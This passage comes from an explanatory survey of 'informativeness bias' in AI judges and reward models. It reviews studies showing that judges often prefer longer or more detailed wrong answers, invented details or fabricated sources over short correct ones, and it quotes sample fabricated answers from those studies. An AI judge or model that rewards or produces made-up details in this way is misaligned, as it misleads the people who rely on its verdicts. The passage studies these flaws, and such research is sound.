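However, the agreement figures cover all pairs, and the correctness-driven subset is the smaller one. A sample of 100 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge contains only about 32 correctness-driven pairs. If all nine disagreements were among them, GPT-4o's labels would be disputed for more than a quarter of that subset.

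The check also cannot show whether the rubric is right, because the people and GPT-4o both used it. Before listing the four qualities to focus on, the prompt defines informativeness by relevance, completeness and conciseness, and explains conciseness as avoiding "unnecessary details or digressions". This conflicts with the paper's definition, under which an answer is more informative if it goes beyond a minimal reply. A labeller that gave weight to conciseness would often prefer the shorter answer. GPT-4o apparently gave it little, since Zou and colleagues describe the rambling balloon answer as the more informative one, although it should have lost by the prompt's standard of relevance.

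GPT-4o also may not be able to judge informativeness separately from general quality. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) found that when LLMs scored texts on several qualities, their scores for different qualities were much more closely correlated than human scores were. Even GPT-4 confused the qualities. Researchers who study human raters call a similar effect "halo", and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures it in LLMs that grade essays. If GPT-4o's informativeness labels have a halo, they partly reflect which answer looks better overall to a reader who can't see the image. A high IB would then mean that a VLM judge mostly follows this text-only impression, which is a broader fault than preferring detailed answers.

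GPT-4o's score has a further problem because GPT-4o both labels informativeness and serves as a judge. If it makes the same mistakes in both roles, they raise its own IB score and lower the scores of judges that do not share them. This could explain some of the 18-point gap between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. It is unlikely to be the main cause of the bias, because LLaVA-1.6-34B scores slightly higher than GPT-4o and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B scores only 6 points lower. Labels from a different model, or from people on a larger sample, would show how much of GPT-4o's score comes from agreement with its own labels.

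### Judges from 2026

The eight judges date from 2023 to 2025, so they were at least a generation old when Zou and colleagues presented the work at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. No one appears to have published an IB score for a model released in 2026.

The closest evidence comes from text judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. One test used 500 pairs in which both answers were correct but one was clearer. They padded one answer with extra words and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt again. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding. All five 2026 judges penalised it, often enough to turn against the clearer answer when that was the padded one.

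Newer judges may therefore be less likely to favor an answer for its extra words. But padding adds no new claims, and both answers in each of these pairs were correct, so the judges never had to choose between an informative wrong answer and a less informative correct one.

*VIABLE* (2026) tests how well VLM judges diagnose faults in answers meant to assist visually impaired people. The best judge, GPT-5.4, correctly identified 52.6% of single planted faults, and the best open-source judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, identified 24.6%. Newer VLM judges still have trouble pinpointing errors, which they would need to do to reject a detailed but false answer. *VIABLE* does not sort its answers by informativeness, so its results cannot show whether GPT-5.4 has a lower IB than GPT-4o.

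## How the bias differs from a preference for length or for specific detail

More informative answers are usually longer, so a judge that favors long answers will often pick the more informative one too. If informativeness bias were only length bias, developers could correct it with the methods they already have for length.

### The length bias score

Zou and colleagues measure length bias (LB) with the same subtraction that Saito and colleagues used:

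$$\text{LB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{longer preferred}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{shorter preferred}}$$

A positive score means the judge leans towards longer answers, and a negative score means it leans towards shorter ones. These are the scores on MLLM-as-a-Judge, in percentage points, with the ratio of the two added.

| Judge | IB | LB | LB ÷ IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 32.9 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 52.9 | 26.7 | 0.50 |
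| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 47.1 | 25.8 | 0.55 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6 | 9.9 | 0.24 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 29.5 | 19.3 | 0.65 |

IB is higher than LB for every judge, by 10 points for Phi and 31 for Gemini, so length can't be the whole explanation. If a judge responded to length and informativeness made no further difference to its accuracy, its IB would equal its LB multiplied by the degree to which length and informativeness go together in the benchmark. That factor can't exceed 1, so IB couldn't exceed LB.

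### Padding the shorter answer

To control for length, Zou and colleagues also had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair to match the longer one, only by repeating existing content or adding wordiness. They then kept the pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than five words and recalculated IB.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, before → after | VL-RewardBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
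| GPT-4o | 59.0 → 44.6 | 58.6 → 45.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 52.9 → 40.2 | 55.4 → 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 → 36.7 | 60.6 → 42.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6 → 33.7 | 31.6 → 26.0 |

Between 61% and 83% of the original bias score remains after controlling for length. Even when two answers are equally long, a judge does much worse if people preferred the less informative one. Instructions to ignore length, or tools that equalise it, will therefore leave most of the problem in place.

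The exact size of the remainder is less certain, because padding can make an answer worse. One VL-RewardBench question asks which animal is in an image, and the two answers are the single word "Boar" and a 28-word response. To bring the pair within the limit, GPT-4o would have to stretch "Boar" to at least 23 words without adding information. Gu and colleagues raise this concern about the method in general, since a longer rewrite may change an answer's fluency or style even if the information stays the same. They suggest comparing several answers sampled from a model instead, but it is hard to ensure that those answers are equally good.

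The padded answer is usually the less informative one. A judge that penalises padding will therefore pick the more informative answer more often in both subsets, which raises IB, while a judge that favours length itself will pick it less often, which lowers IB. The scores after padding combine both effects, so the remaining 26.0 to 45.5 points may overestimate what informativeness contributes by itself. The test would probably work even less well on the 2026 text judges that Lukassen and colleagues studied, which penalised padding.

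The five-word limit also changes the sample, because pairs with a one-word answer were probably excluded most often. Zou and colleagues do not report how many pairs met the limit.

### Whether informativeness causes length bias

Zou and colleagues go further and call informativeness bias the root cause of length bias. On this view, judges prefer long answers because they tend to contain more information. This is plausible, but the padding test doesn't establish it. The test shows that judges still prefer more informative answers when length is held constant. To show that length bias comes from informativeness, they would have to vary length while holding informativeness constant and find no preference for longer answers.

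The results even count slightly against the claim. If judges responded only to informativeness, adding empty words to an answer would not have changed IB, but IB fell by 6 to 24 points. Some of the drop may come from the change in the sample, but the simpler explanation is that these judges also give some credit for length itself.

The ratios in the first table offer another check. Let $a$ be the share of informativeness-driven pairs among those in which people preferred the longer answer, and $b$ the share among those in which people preferred the shorter one. If length makes no difference to the judge's accuracy beyond what informativeness explains, then

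$$\text{LB} = (a - b)\,\text{IB}$$

Both $a$ and $b$ are properties of the benchmark, so the ratio of LB to IB should be the same for every judge. It is nearly the same for GPT-4o, Llama and LLaVA-OneVision, at 0.50 to 0.56, but only 0.24 for Gemini. At a ratio of 0.55, Gemini's LB would be about 22 instead of the measured 9.9. Either Gemini treats length differently from the other judges, or it responds to something that accompanies length, such as the number of mistakes in an answer. Informativeness may account for most of the length bias in some judges, but it can't be the only cause in all of them.

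### Desirability and information mass

The idea that length stands in for content is older than the work on VLM judges. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed that a text judge's view of an answer has two parts. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it grows with length. For an instruction $x$, an answer $z$ and a judge $e$, they assume that the perceived quality is

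$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

where $D$ is desirability and $H$ is information mass. They measure $H$ by conditional entropy, which in general means the uncertainty about one thing that remains for somebody who already knows another. An answer that the question makes easy to predict has little of it. Entropy takes no account of truth, so an invented park name can add as much as a real one. The split is therefore close to the one between correctness and informativeness.

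Hu and colleagues tested the two parts on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 was both the baseline and the judge, so its ordinary answers have a win rate of 50% by definition. In the first group of tests, the researchers varied desirability and kept entropy roughly constant. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers that GPT-4 wrote to be illogical, biased, inconsistent or toxic had much lower win rates still.

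The second group varied the amount of information. GPT-4's answers won 16.0% of comparisons when it was told to be concise and 65.8% when it was told to be detailed. A third prompt, which asked for a "richly detailed" answer that was also relevant and logical, raised the win rate to 70.16%, so asking for detail alone produced most of the gain. Ten reward models also ranked the detailed answers first, the ordinary ones second and the concise ones last.

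The copying test is good evidence that GPT-4 did not reward length itself. Weaker judges may reward it, since the copied text had a much higher win rate when Llama3-8B was the judge.

A preference for detail is not necessarily a mistake. Hu and colleagues also had 25 people from the technology industry compare the answers, and the detailed ones won 61.6% of the human comparisons, four points less than when GPT-4 was the judge. On open-ended requests, where most answers are acceptable, people and model judges largely agree in preferring more detail.

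The researchers then matched lengths differently from Zou and colleagues. They had GPT-4 write five baseline answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and compared each test answer with the baseline from its own band. The win rate of the detailed answers dropped from 65.8% to 55.4%, so they lost about two thirds of their advantage, whereas padding had removed at most 39% of IB. The two figures measure different things, but some of the gap is probably due to the method, because a longer GPT-4 baseline also contains more information. Matching by band therefore matches information as well as length, which makes comparisons between models fairer, but padding, despite its faults, is better for separating a preference for length from a preference for information.

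The plus sign in the formula has less support. Hu and colleagues changed one part at a time, and a product of desirability and information mass would fit those results equally well. The choice matters when an answer is both detailed and wrong. If the two parts are added, extra detail helps a false answer as much as a true one, and enough of it can outweigh any error. If they are multiplied, detail helps a false answer less, and an answer with no desirability gains nothing from it. None of the tests compared brief and detailed versions of both a correct and an incorrect answer.

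One of Hu and colleagues' results also fits the simple sum badly. Answers of 800 to 1,000 words had slightly higher entropy than answers of 600 to 800 words, but won fewer comparisons (67.0% versus 71.2%). They explain that very long answers lose desirability, for instance because they become less consistent. That may well be true, but desirability would then depend on length, which their definition excludes.

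### Numbers, technical terms and named sources

Judges may also give more credence to answers with specific details, including numbers, complex terminology and citations of authoritative sources, which *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) calls concreteness bias. According to Gu and colleagues, this is harmful because judges neglect whether those details are correct, which encourages models to make them up.

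Concreteness and informativeness overlap but are not the same. Mentioning that Volkswagen is a German manufacturer makes an answer more informative, even though it adds no number, technical term or source. Replacing "an aircraft" with "a Boeing 747" makes an answer more concrete but adds no claim.

Park and colleagues built a test of 80 pairs of answers, in which one answer is objectively wrong but has some superficial appeal. They found that a judge's accuracy fell once the wrong answer was more than twice as long as the right one, so in the pairs that do not test length, they kept each answer under twice the length of the other. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on three of their six types of pair.

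| Judge | Length | Concreteness | Empty reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 92.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.6 | 60.7 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 61.8 | 89.3 | 65.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (reward model) | 47.1 | 100.0 | 69.2 |

RM-Mistral-7B was never misled by concrete details but chose the wrong long answer about half the time, so a judge can have one bias without the other. However, each type has only 13 to 17 pairs, so a single pair changes the result by 6 to 8 percentage points.

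The "empty reference" pairs are closest to the park-bench example. For example, the user asks for a summary but forgets to include the text. The good answer asks for the text or says it is missing, and the bad one summarises a text that does not exist. GPT-4o did well on the other two types but was right only half the time on this one. It apparently had more trouble with an answer that invents its whole subject than with one that adds figures to a mistake.

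Judges do not always favour the more specific answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then rewrite them again into plain versions, so that both answers in each pair were rewrites. One feature was vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones. On the vagueness pairs, four reward models disagreed with the majority of three human annotators more than half the time, mostly because they favoured the vague version too often. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same tendency. The judges may be rewarding the number of points an answer covers, whether or not it says anything precise about them. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another reason, that vague statements are harder to prove false and so attract fewer penalties in the training data.

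### Authority and rich content

Gu and colleagues treat authority bias as another name for concreteness bias, whereas *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists it separately, as the influence of authoritative references on a judge. The separate definition is more useful here because a citation gives the reader a reason to believe the answer's claims without adding information about the subject.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, distinguish authority bias from verbosity bias and from "rich content" bias, a preference for elaborate answers even when the elaboration is unnecessary. Of these terms, rich-content bias sounds most like informativeness bias, but it concerns a choice between a plain answer and an elaborate one that are equally correct, so the judge's preference is at worst a matter of taste.

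Judges scored single answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the clean answers an average of 9.12, compared with 8.78 for answers with added wordiness and 3.94 for answers with an incorrect or irrelevant reference. These lower scores offer limited reassurance, because the researchers had selected the 50 questions whose clean answers GPT-4o scored highest. That left less than a point of room for any version to score better, so the design can detect a penalty but would mostly miss a reward. The researchers also write that they revised each altered answer until GPT-4o scored it at 9 or more, which is hard to reconcile with a later average of 3.94 from the same model.

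### Citations in scientific answers

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, estimated the separate effects of citations, length and content on real preferences. Their main dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, with verdicts from 102 researchers. Four open LLM judges evaluated the same pairs in both orders. Hou and colleagues then fitted a regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the other features stay the same. They measured citation diversity by how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources, and unique content by how much of an answer's meaning the other answer does not cover.

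The figures below are percentage-point changes in the chance of winning when a feature increases by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

| | Citation diversity | Number of citations | Length | Unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8* | −3.5* | −1.2 | +4.2* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +7.5* | −2.1* | +10.1* | +11.3* |
| Gemma-3-27B | +5.2* | +1.4 | +11.1* | +13.5* |
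| Qwen3-30B | +6.2* | −0.4 | +9.4* | +18.0* |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | +7.0* | −12.8* | 0.0 | +9.2* |

Skywork, the only one of the four models trained specifically as a judge, favours unique content and is indifferent to length. This is the clearest evidence from text judges that one preference can exist without the other. All four judges also respond more strongly than people do to unique content and to a variety of sources, even though the judges can't open the sources and the human annotators could. None of them simply rewards more citations.

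The results are correlations, and they differ on ResearchQA, a smaller dataset of 169 pairs. On that dataset, people strongly preferred longer answers (+21.4 points), and Qwen was the only judge that showed a clear preference for unique content. The measure of unique content also does not account for whether the content is true.

Hou and colleagues tested how judges react to faulty citations by altering the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and leaving its text unchanged. Wrong years or scrambled titles made all four judges less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points, so the references do affect their choices. But random past years reduced an answer's chances more than future years did, whereas a judge checking whether the sources could exist would presumably penalize future years more.

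### One answer changed four ways

Suppose a user asks what kind of aircraft is in a photograph. The image supports the plain answer, "It is a commercial airliner", but does not confirm the aircraft's model. The judge compares this answer with one of the following.

| Change | Second answer | What a preference for it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| More words | "The aircraft that you can see in this image is an aircraft of the commercial airliner type." | Length bias |
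| True background | "It is a commercial airliner, which airlines use to carry passengers." | Rich-content bias, or a reasonable liking for context |
| Unsupported detail | "It is a Boeing 747." | Informativeness bias and concreteness bias |
| Invented source | "It is a commercial airliner, according to the World Airliner Register." | Authority bias |

The Boeing answer has the same number of words as the plain one, so length can't explain a preference for it. It is also the only version that says more about the aircraft than the photograph shows, and the judge has to check the photograph to detect this. In a typical benchmark pair, the longer answer would name the aircraft model, add some background and perhaps mention a source. A verdict for that answer would not show which of these led to the judge's choice. Researchers calculate IB from such verdicts, so it can't separate them either.

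## Evidence from judges of text

Researchers who study text judges often create the flawed answers themselves, so they know which answer is wrong and can control how elaborate it is. Their studies do not use the term "informativeness bias", and some test for something closer to it than others, but several pair a short correct answer with a longer wrong one.

### Short correct answers against longer flawed ones

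*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) provides the most direct comparison. Wu and Aji chose 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, and left out mathematics, coding and creative writing. GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each question, one of about 100 words and one of about 50 for each of six kinds of answer. Four kinds differed in their factual errors, with none, one minor error, about three minor errors or about three major ones. The other two were factually correct but contained spelling or grammar mistakes. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that did not fit the description. The 12 answers to each question form 66 pairs, so 40 questions and two orders of presentation give 5,280 comparisons.

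The minor errors were mainly invented names and wrong numbers. One flawed answer about stress recommends ten hours of sleep and meditation with "a professional like John Zen". Like the invented park name, this name is a false detail that can make the answer seem more informative. The major errors were bad advice or plainly false statements, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day.

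GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, judged all the pairs with a prompt that listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two kinds of answer have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score $E_A$ of 0.5. After each comparison, A's rating changes by $32(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, so a surprising result moves the rating more than a predictable one. Ratings start at about 1000. Because the order of the comparisons affects the final ratings, Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders.

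The table gives the ratings for five of the 12 kinds of answer, including those from two groups of human raters.

| Answer | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1482 | 1320 | 1091 | 1162 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1206 | 1182 | 1032 | 1024 |
| Correct, 50 words | 1096 | 1052 | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 861 | 979 | 1025 | 892 |
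| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 771 | 904 | 1015 | 1108 |

GPT-4 rated the long answers with several minor errors 110 points above the short correct ones. The formula turns this into an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-110/400}} \approx 0.65$$

so the flawed answer should win about 65% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. For Claude-1 the figure is 68%. These are estimates from ratings that depend on all 12 kinds of answer, and the actual share of wins between these two kinds could be somewhat different.

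GPT-4 did penalize errors. Its ratings imply that a correct 100-word answer would beat one of the same length with several minor errors 83% of the time. Those errors lowered an answer's rating by 276 points, but halving the length of a correct answer lowered it by 386. For Claude-1, the reductions were 138 and 268 points. Both models rated the short correct answer above the long one with major errors.

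This experiment comes close to measuring informativeness bias, because a 50-word answer normally makes fewer points than a 100-word answer to the same question, but it can't separate the effect of the number of points from that of the number of words. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not reward repeated text, which makes a pure preference for length less likely, at least for that judge. The judging prompt asked for detail, so the judges had some reason to mark the short answers down, though it also asked for accuracy.

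Informativeness does not explain every result in the table, either. GPT-4 rated correct answers in bad grammar 90 points below well-written answers with major factual errors. Both kinds of answer have the same length, so GPT-4 was presumably penalising the language. The experts rated the correct answers in bad grammar 216 points higher than the well-written ones with errors.

### Bias in human raters

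Human judges also preferred long answers with errors to short correct ones. Wu and Aji recruited 377 crowd workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. All had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%, and they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict. They still rated the long answers with minor errors above the short correct ones, 1032 to 970, which implies a win rate of 59% for the long answers. Even the long answers with major errors were rated 1025.

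The experts rated the long flawed answers and the short correct ones almost equally, at 1024 and 1029. They were people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were well qualified to judge the English but not necessarily the facts. The 20 experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, so each kind of answer appeared about 33 times. By a rough calculation, each rating is uncertain by about 60 points, so the near tie could hide a moderate preference in either direction.

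Wu and Aji also conclude that people are indecisive, partly because the ratings based on human judgments stay closer to 1000 than those based on the models' judgments. This inference is reasonable for the crowd workers, who judged the full set. It is weaker for the experts, who judged only part of the set. A rating moves by at most 32 points per comparison, so theirs had less opportunity to spread out.

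Crowd workers and experts hardly agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.08, where 0 is chance), and neither did experts and GPT-4 (0.09). GPT-4 and Claude-1 reached 0.51, but they may share the same preference for longer answers, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is right. Zheng and colleagues had reported high agreement. Wu and Aji attribute much of the difference to ties and inconsistent verdicts, which Zheng and colleagues excluded from their headline figure. When they included them, agreement fell to about 60%. Wu and Aji call this slightly better than guessing, which is a little harsh, since guessing among three outcomes would match only about a third of the time.

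All this weakens the assumption that human labels are unbiased. If annotators choose a longer, wrong answer over a short, right one, the pair enters the informativeness-driven subset. If the judge and the annotators tend to be misled by the same answers, the pairs left in the correctness-driven subset have more obvious errors. The judge does better on these, so its measured IB is probably too low.

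How much this affects the published IB scores depends on who labelled the data. The hand-corrected labels in MLLM-as-a-Judge are probably better than crowd labels, but the near tie among Wu and Aji's experts suggests that education alone does not remove the problem.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that larger, open preference datasets also favor longer answers, which are preferred in 56–63% of pairs. Longer answers are often better, so this is not in itself a bias, but a reward model can learn from such data that length predicts approval. *JudgeBench* argues that hard questions make the problem worse, because people under time pressure may choose the longer or more plausible-sounding answer when they can't check the reasoning.

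### Judging accuracy separately

Wu and Aji also replaced the single verdict with separate queries for accuracy, helpfulness and language, each with its own Elo ratings. GPT-4's ratings changed as follows.

| What GPT-4 judged | Correct, 100 words | Correct, 50 words | Several minor errors, 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1482 | 1096 | 1206 |
| Accuracy | 1200 | 1158 | 993 |
| Helpfulness | 1384 | 1009 | 1248 |
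| Language | 1415 | 1199 | 1200 |

In verdicts on accuracy, the short correct answers score 165 points higher than the long flawed ones. The short answers' expected win rate is 72%, compared with 35% in the overall verdicts. Halving the length of a correct answer lowers its accuracy score by only 42 points. In verdicts on helpfulness, the long flawed answers have an expected win rate of 80%.

GPT-4 often identified the more accurate answer, but its overall verdicts followed its helpfulness judgments more closely than its accuracy judgments. Scoring accuracy and helpfulness separately shows when the two conflict. A developer who needs one winner still has to choose how much accuracy should count, but others can inspect that choice.

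The method did not help the crowd workers. When asked only about accuracy, they still rated long answers with minor errors above short correct ones (1036 to 963), and they rated the short correct answers barely above short answers with major errors (963 to 955). The experts again rated the long flawed answers and the short correct ones almost equally (1044 to 1040). This near tie is more troubling than the one on overall quality, because length and depth should not affect a judgment of accuracy. The experts probably missed many of the invented names and numbers.

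*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. In response to a single prompt, the judge had to state a preference on each of five criteria and an overall preference. The prompt did not specify how much each criterion should count. The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

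The researchers then compared the tested models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. They used Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The figures are averages over the four judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
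| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues infer that judges give most weight to style and completeness. The correlations are consistent with this but do not establish it. Correctness also correlates strongly with the overall score (0.881), and good models tend to do better on several criteria at once. Safety has a low correlation partly because most of the models had nearly the same safety score. The 0.999 correlation between style and the overall score is suspiciously high. The same judge gives both ratings in the same response, so its style rating may mostly restate its overall verdict, similar to the halo effect that may affect GPT-4o's informativeness labels.

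Completeness is the criterion closest to informativeness, and conciseness is roughly its opposite. Judges that reward informative answers would likely produce the contrast between 0.963 and 0.114, but it would also appear if the better models wrote more complete answers.

### The cost of a false fact

In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues avoided the problem with correlations by altering the answers and measuring how the score changed. They applied one type of change at a time to all the answers of the highest-scoring model, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

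The researchers made each answer wrong by changing one important fact by hand, for example from "always" to "never". The model lost 13% of its original score. It lost 63% when GPT-4o-mini, instructed to keep all the factual claims, instead compressed every answer as much as possible, and 96% when the answers had a sarcastic tone.

This is strong evidence that judges can penalize a serious error less than brevity. The sizes of the two changes are hard to compare, though, because altering one fact leaves nearly all of an answer unchanged, while compression rewrites every sentence. The experiment also compared each altered answer with the baseline model's answer, so it never compared a concise correct answer directly with a detailed wrong one.

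How much information the answers lost in compression depends on how well GPT-4o-mini followed its instructions. If it kept every claim, the judge was penalising a terse style or a low word count. GPT-4o-mini probably also cut some explanations and examples, which would have made the answers less informative.

### Correct answers against more elaborate wrong ones

The same conflict arises when reward models score answers one at a time. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until somebody looks. A reward model gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly said the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the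 wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, higher than that of the correct answer.

Their benchmark repeats this comparison on 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both correct and incorrect. For chat, the researchers had it insert factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators confirmed the errors. For mathematics and code, they sampled several attempts at each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

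Each right answer and each wrong answer then came in three styles: a detailed version in Markdown, which adds formatting such as headings, bold type and lists; the same content in plain text; and a short summary. Pairing each style of right answer with each style of wrong answer gives nine combinations, which fall into three groups.

| Right answer ↓ / wrong answer → | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
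|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the hard pairings, the wrong answer is more elaborate than the right one. In the chat set, for example, concise right answers average 40 tokens (the word pieces that a model processes), and detailed wrong answers average 406.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average accuracy of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested. It was right in 89.0% of easy cases, 74.7% of normal cases and 46.6% of hard cases, the last of which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its accuracy on hard cases was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

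Other models scored higher than that 46.6% on the hard cases at the time, including Nemotron-340B-Reward at 56.1% and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct at 69.4%. But SOLAR was right in only 57.5% of the easy cases, which suggests that it slightly favoured plainer answers. Like the two accuracies behind IB, the hard and easy scores mean little separately.

RM-Bench's easy accuracy minus its hard accuracy is a rough counterpart to IB. Two of its three hard pairings come fairly close to testing informativeness, because they set a correct summary against a wrong full answer, which contains more information as well as more words. The third sets plain text against Markdown with the same content. The published scores combine all three, so the difference also reflects formatting.

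### RM-Bench scores since 2024

Some reward models now do far better. The highest published hard scores appear to be those in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and LLMs selected together. The table compares its two strongest models with older and newer ones.

| Reward model | Results from | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
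|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| The same, experimental "40M" version | 2025 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with the AdaJudge design | 2026 | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 50.5 |
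| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 2026 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |

The experimental model has almost closed the gap without losing accuracy on the easy cases. A small reward model can thus learn not to prefer elaborate wrong answers, at least of the kind in this benchmark. The base model matters as well as the data. With the same 26 million pairs, a Qwen3 model of similar size reached a hard score of 70.1%, compared with 86.5% for Llama.

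The last two rows show that the weakness persists, since a developer who trains a reward model on ordinary public data in 2026 can still get roughly the 2024 result. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) trained several Qwen3-8B reward models on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs, and their hard scores ranged from 34.8% to 43.6%. The standard design, which rates an answer from the model's internal state at the last token, scored lowest. The paper's new design reached 43.0%, but simply averaging the internal states over all tokens did just as well (43.6%). The Gemma model is the one Wang and colleagues started from in their work on debiasing.

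There is less recent evidence on LLM judges. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports overall RM-Bench scores of 72.5% for GPT-4o and 76.1% for its own judge, but does not separate easy cases from hard ones. It claims the best results among open reward models, but its comparison omits the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, the best of which scores 96.0% overall. Nobody appears to have published scores on the hard cases for the leading LLMs of late 2026.

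### Research ideas in persuasive packaging

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested a more recent use of judges, selecting AI-generated research ideas. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for instance by adding words, a grand vision or more confidence. Others changed the substance by removing supporting content ("hollow"), adding a logical weakness ("flawed") or adding real information ("enriched"). Mixed versions did both, for instance by adding claims of vision and novelty to a hollow idea.

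The judges scored each idea separately. On average, they scored a sound idea in plain language higher than a weak idea presented persuasively in 55.4% of cases. This average covers four general-purpose judges and three settings that differed in the scientific literature the judge received, and the results varied greatly.

| Judge | Substance wins against packaging | Range over the three settings | Stronger substance recognised without this conflict |
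|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90% | 85–94% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63% | 42–75% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 57% | 52–63% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 1–25% | 14% |

Three of the four judges do slightly worse on the pairs in the last column, which match, for example, a plain idea against its flawed version or an enriched idea against the plain one. They should do clearly better on these pairs if packaging were the main reason for their failures. The comparison is only approximate because the two sets of pairs are not equally difficult, but many of the failures seem to occur because the judges can't tell strong ideas from weak ones in any style.

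Ties make this worse because Ji and colleagues count a conflict as a success only if the sound idea scores strictly higher. Llama's 1% success rate in the setting without literature probably reflects many ties, because it recognised stronger substance in only 2% of the pairs without the conflict. The paper's title overstates its results, since substance won slightly more often than not and many of its failures may have been ties.

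Of the four studies, this one is the least relevant to informativeness bias. Its packaging is mainly rhetoric, and the hollow idea probably contains less information than the sound one, so a judge that rewarded information would often choose correctly. The benchmark also treats the enriched version as better than the plain one, so it counts a preference for added information as correct.

### Right and wrong answers of equal length

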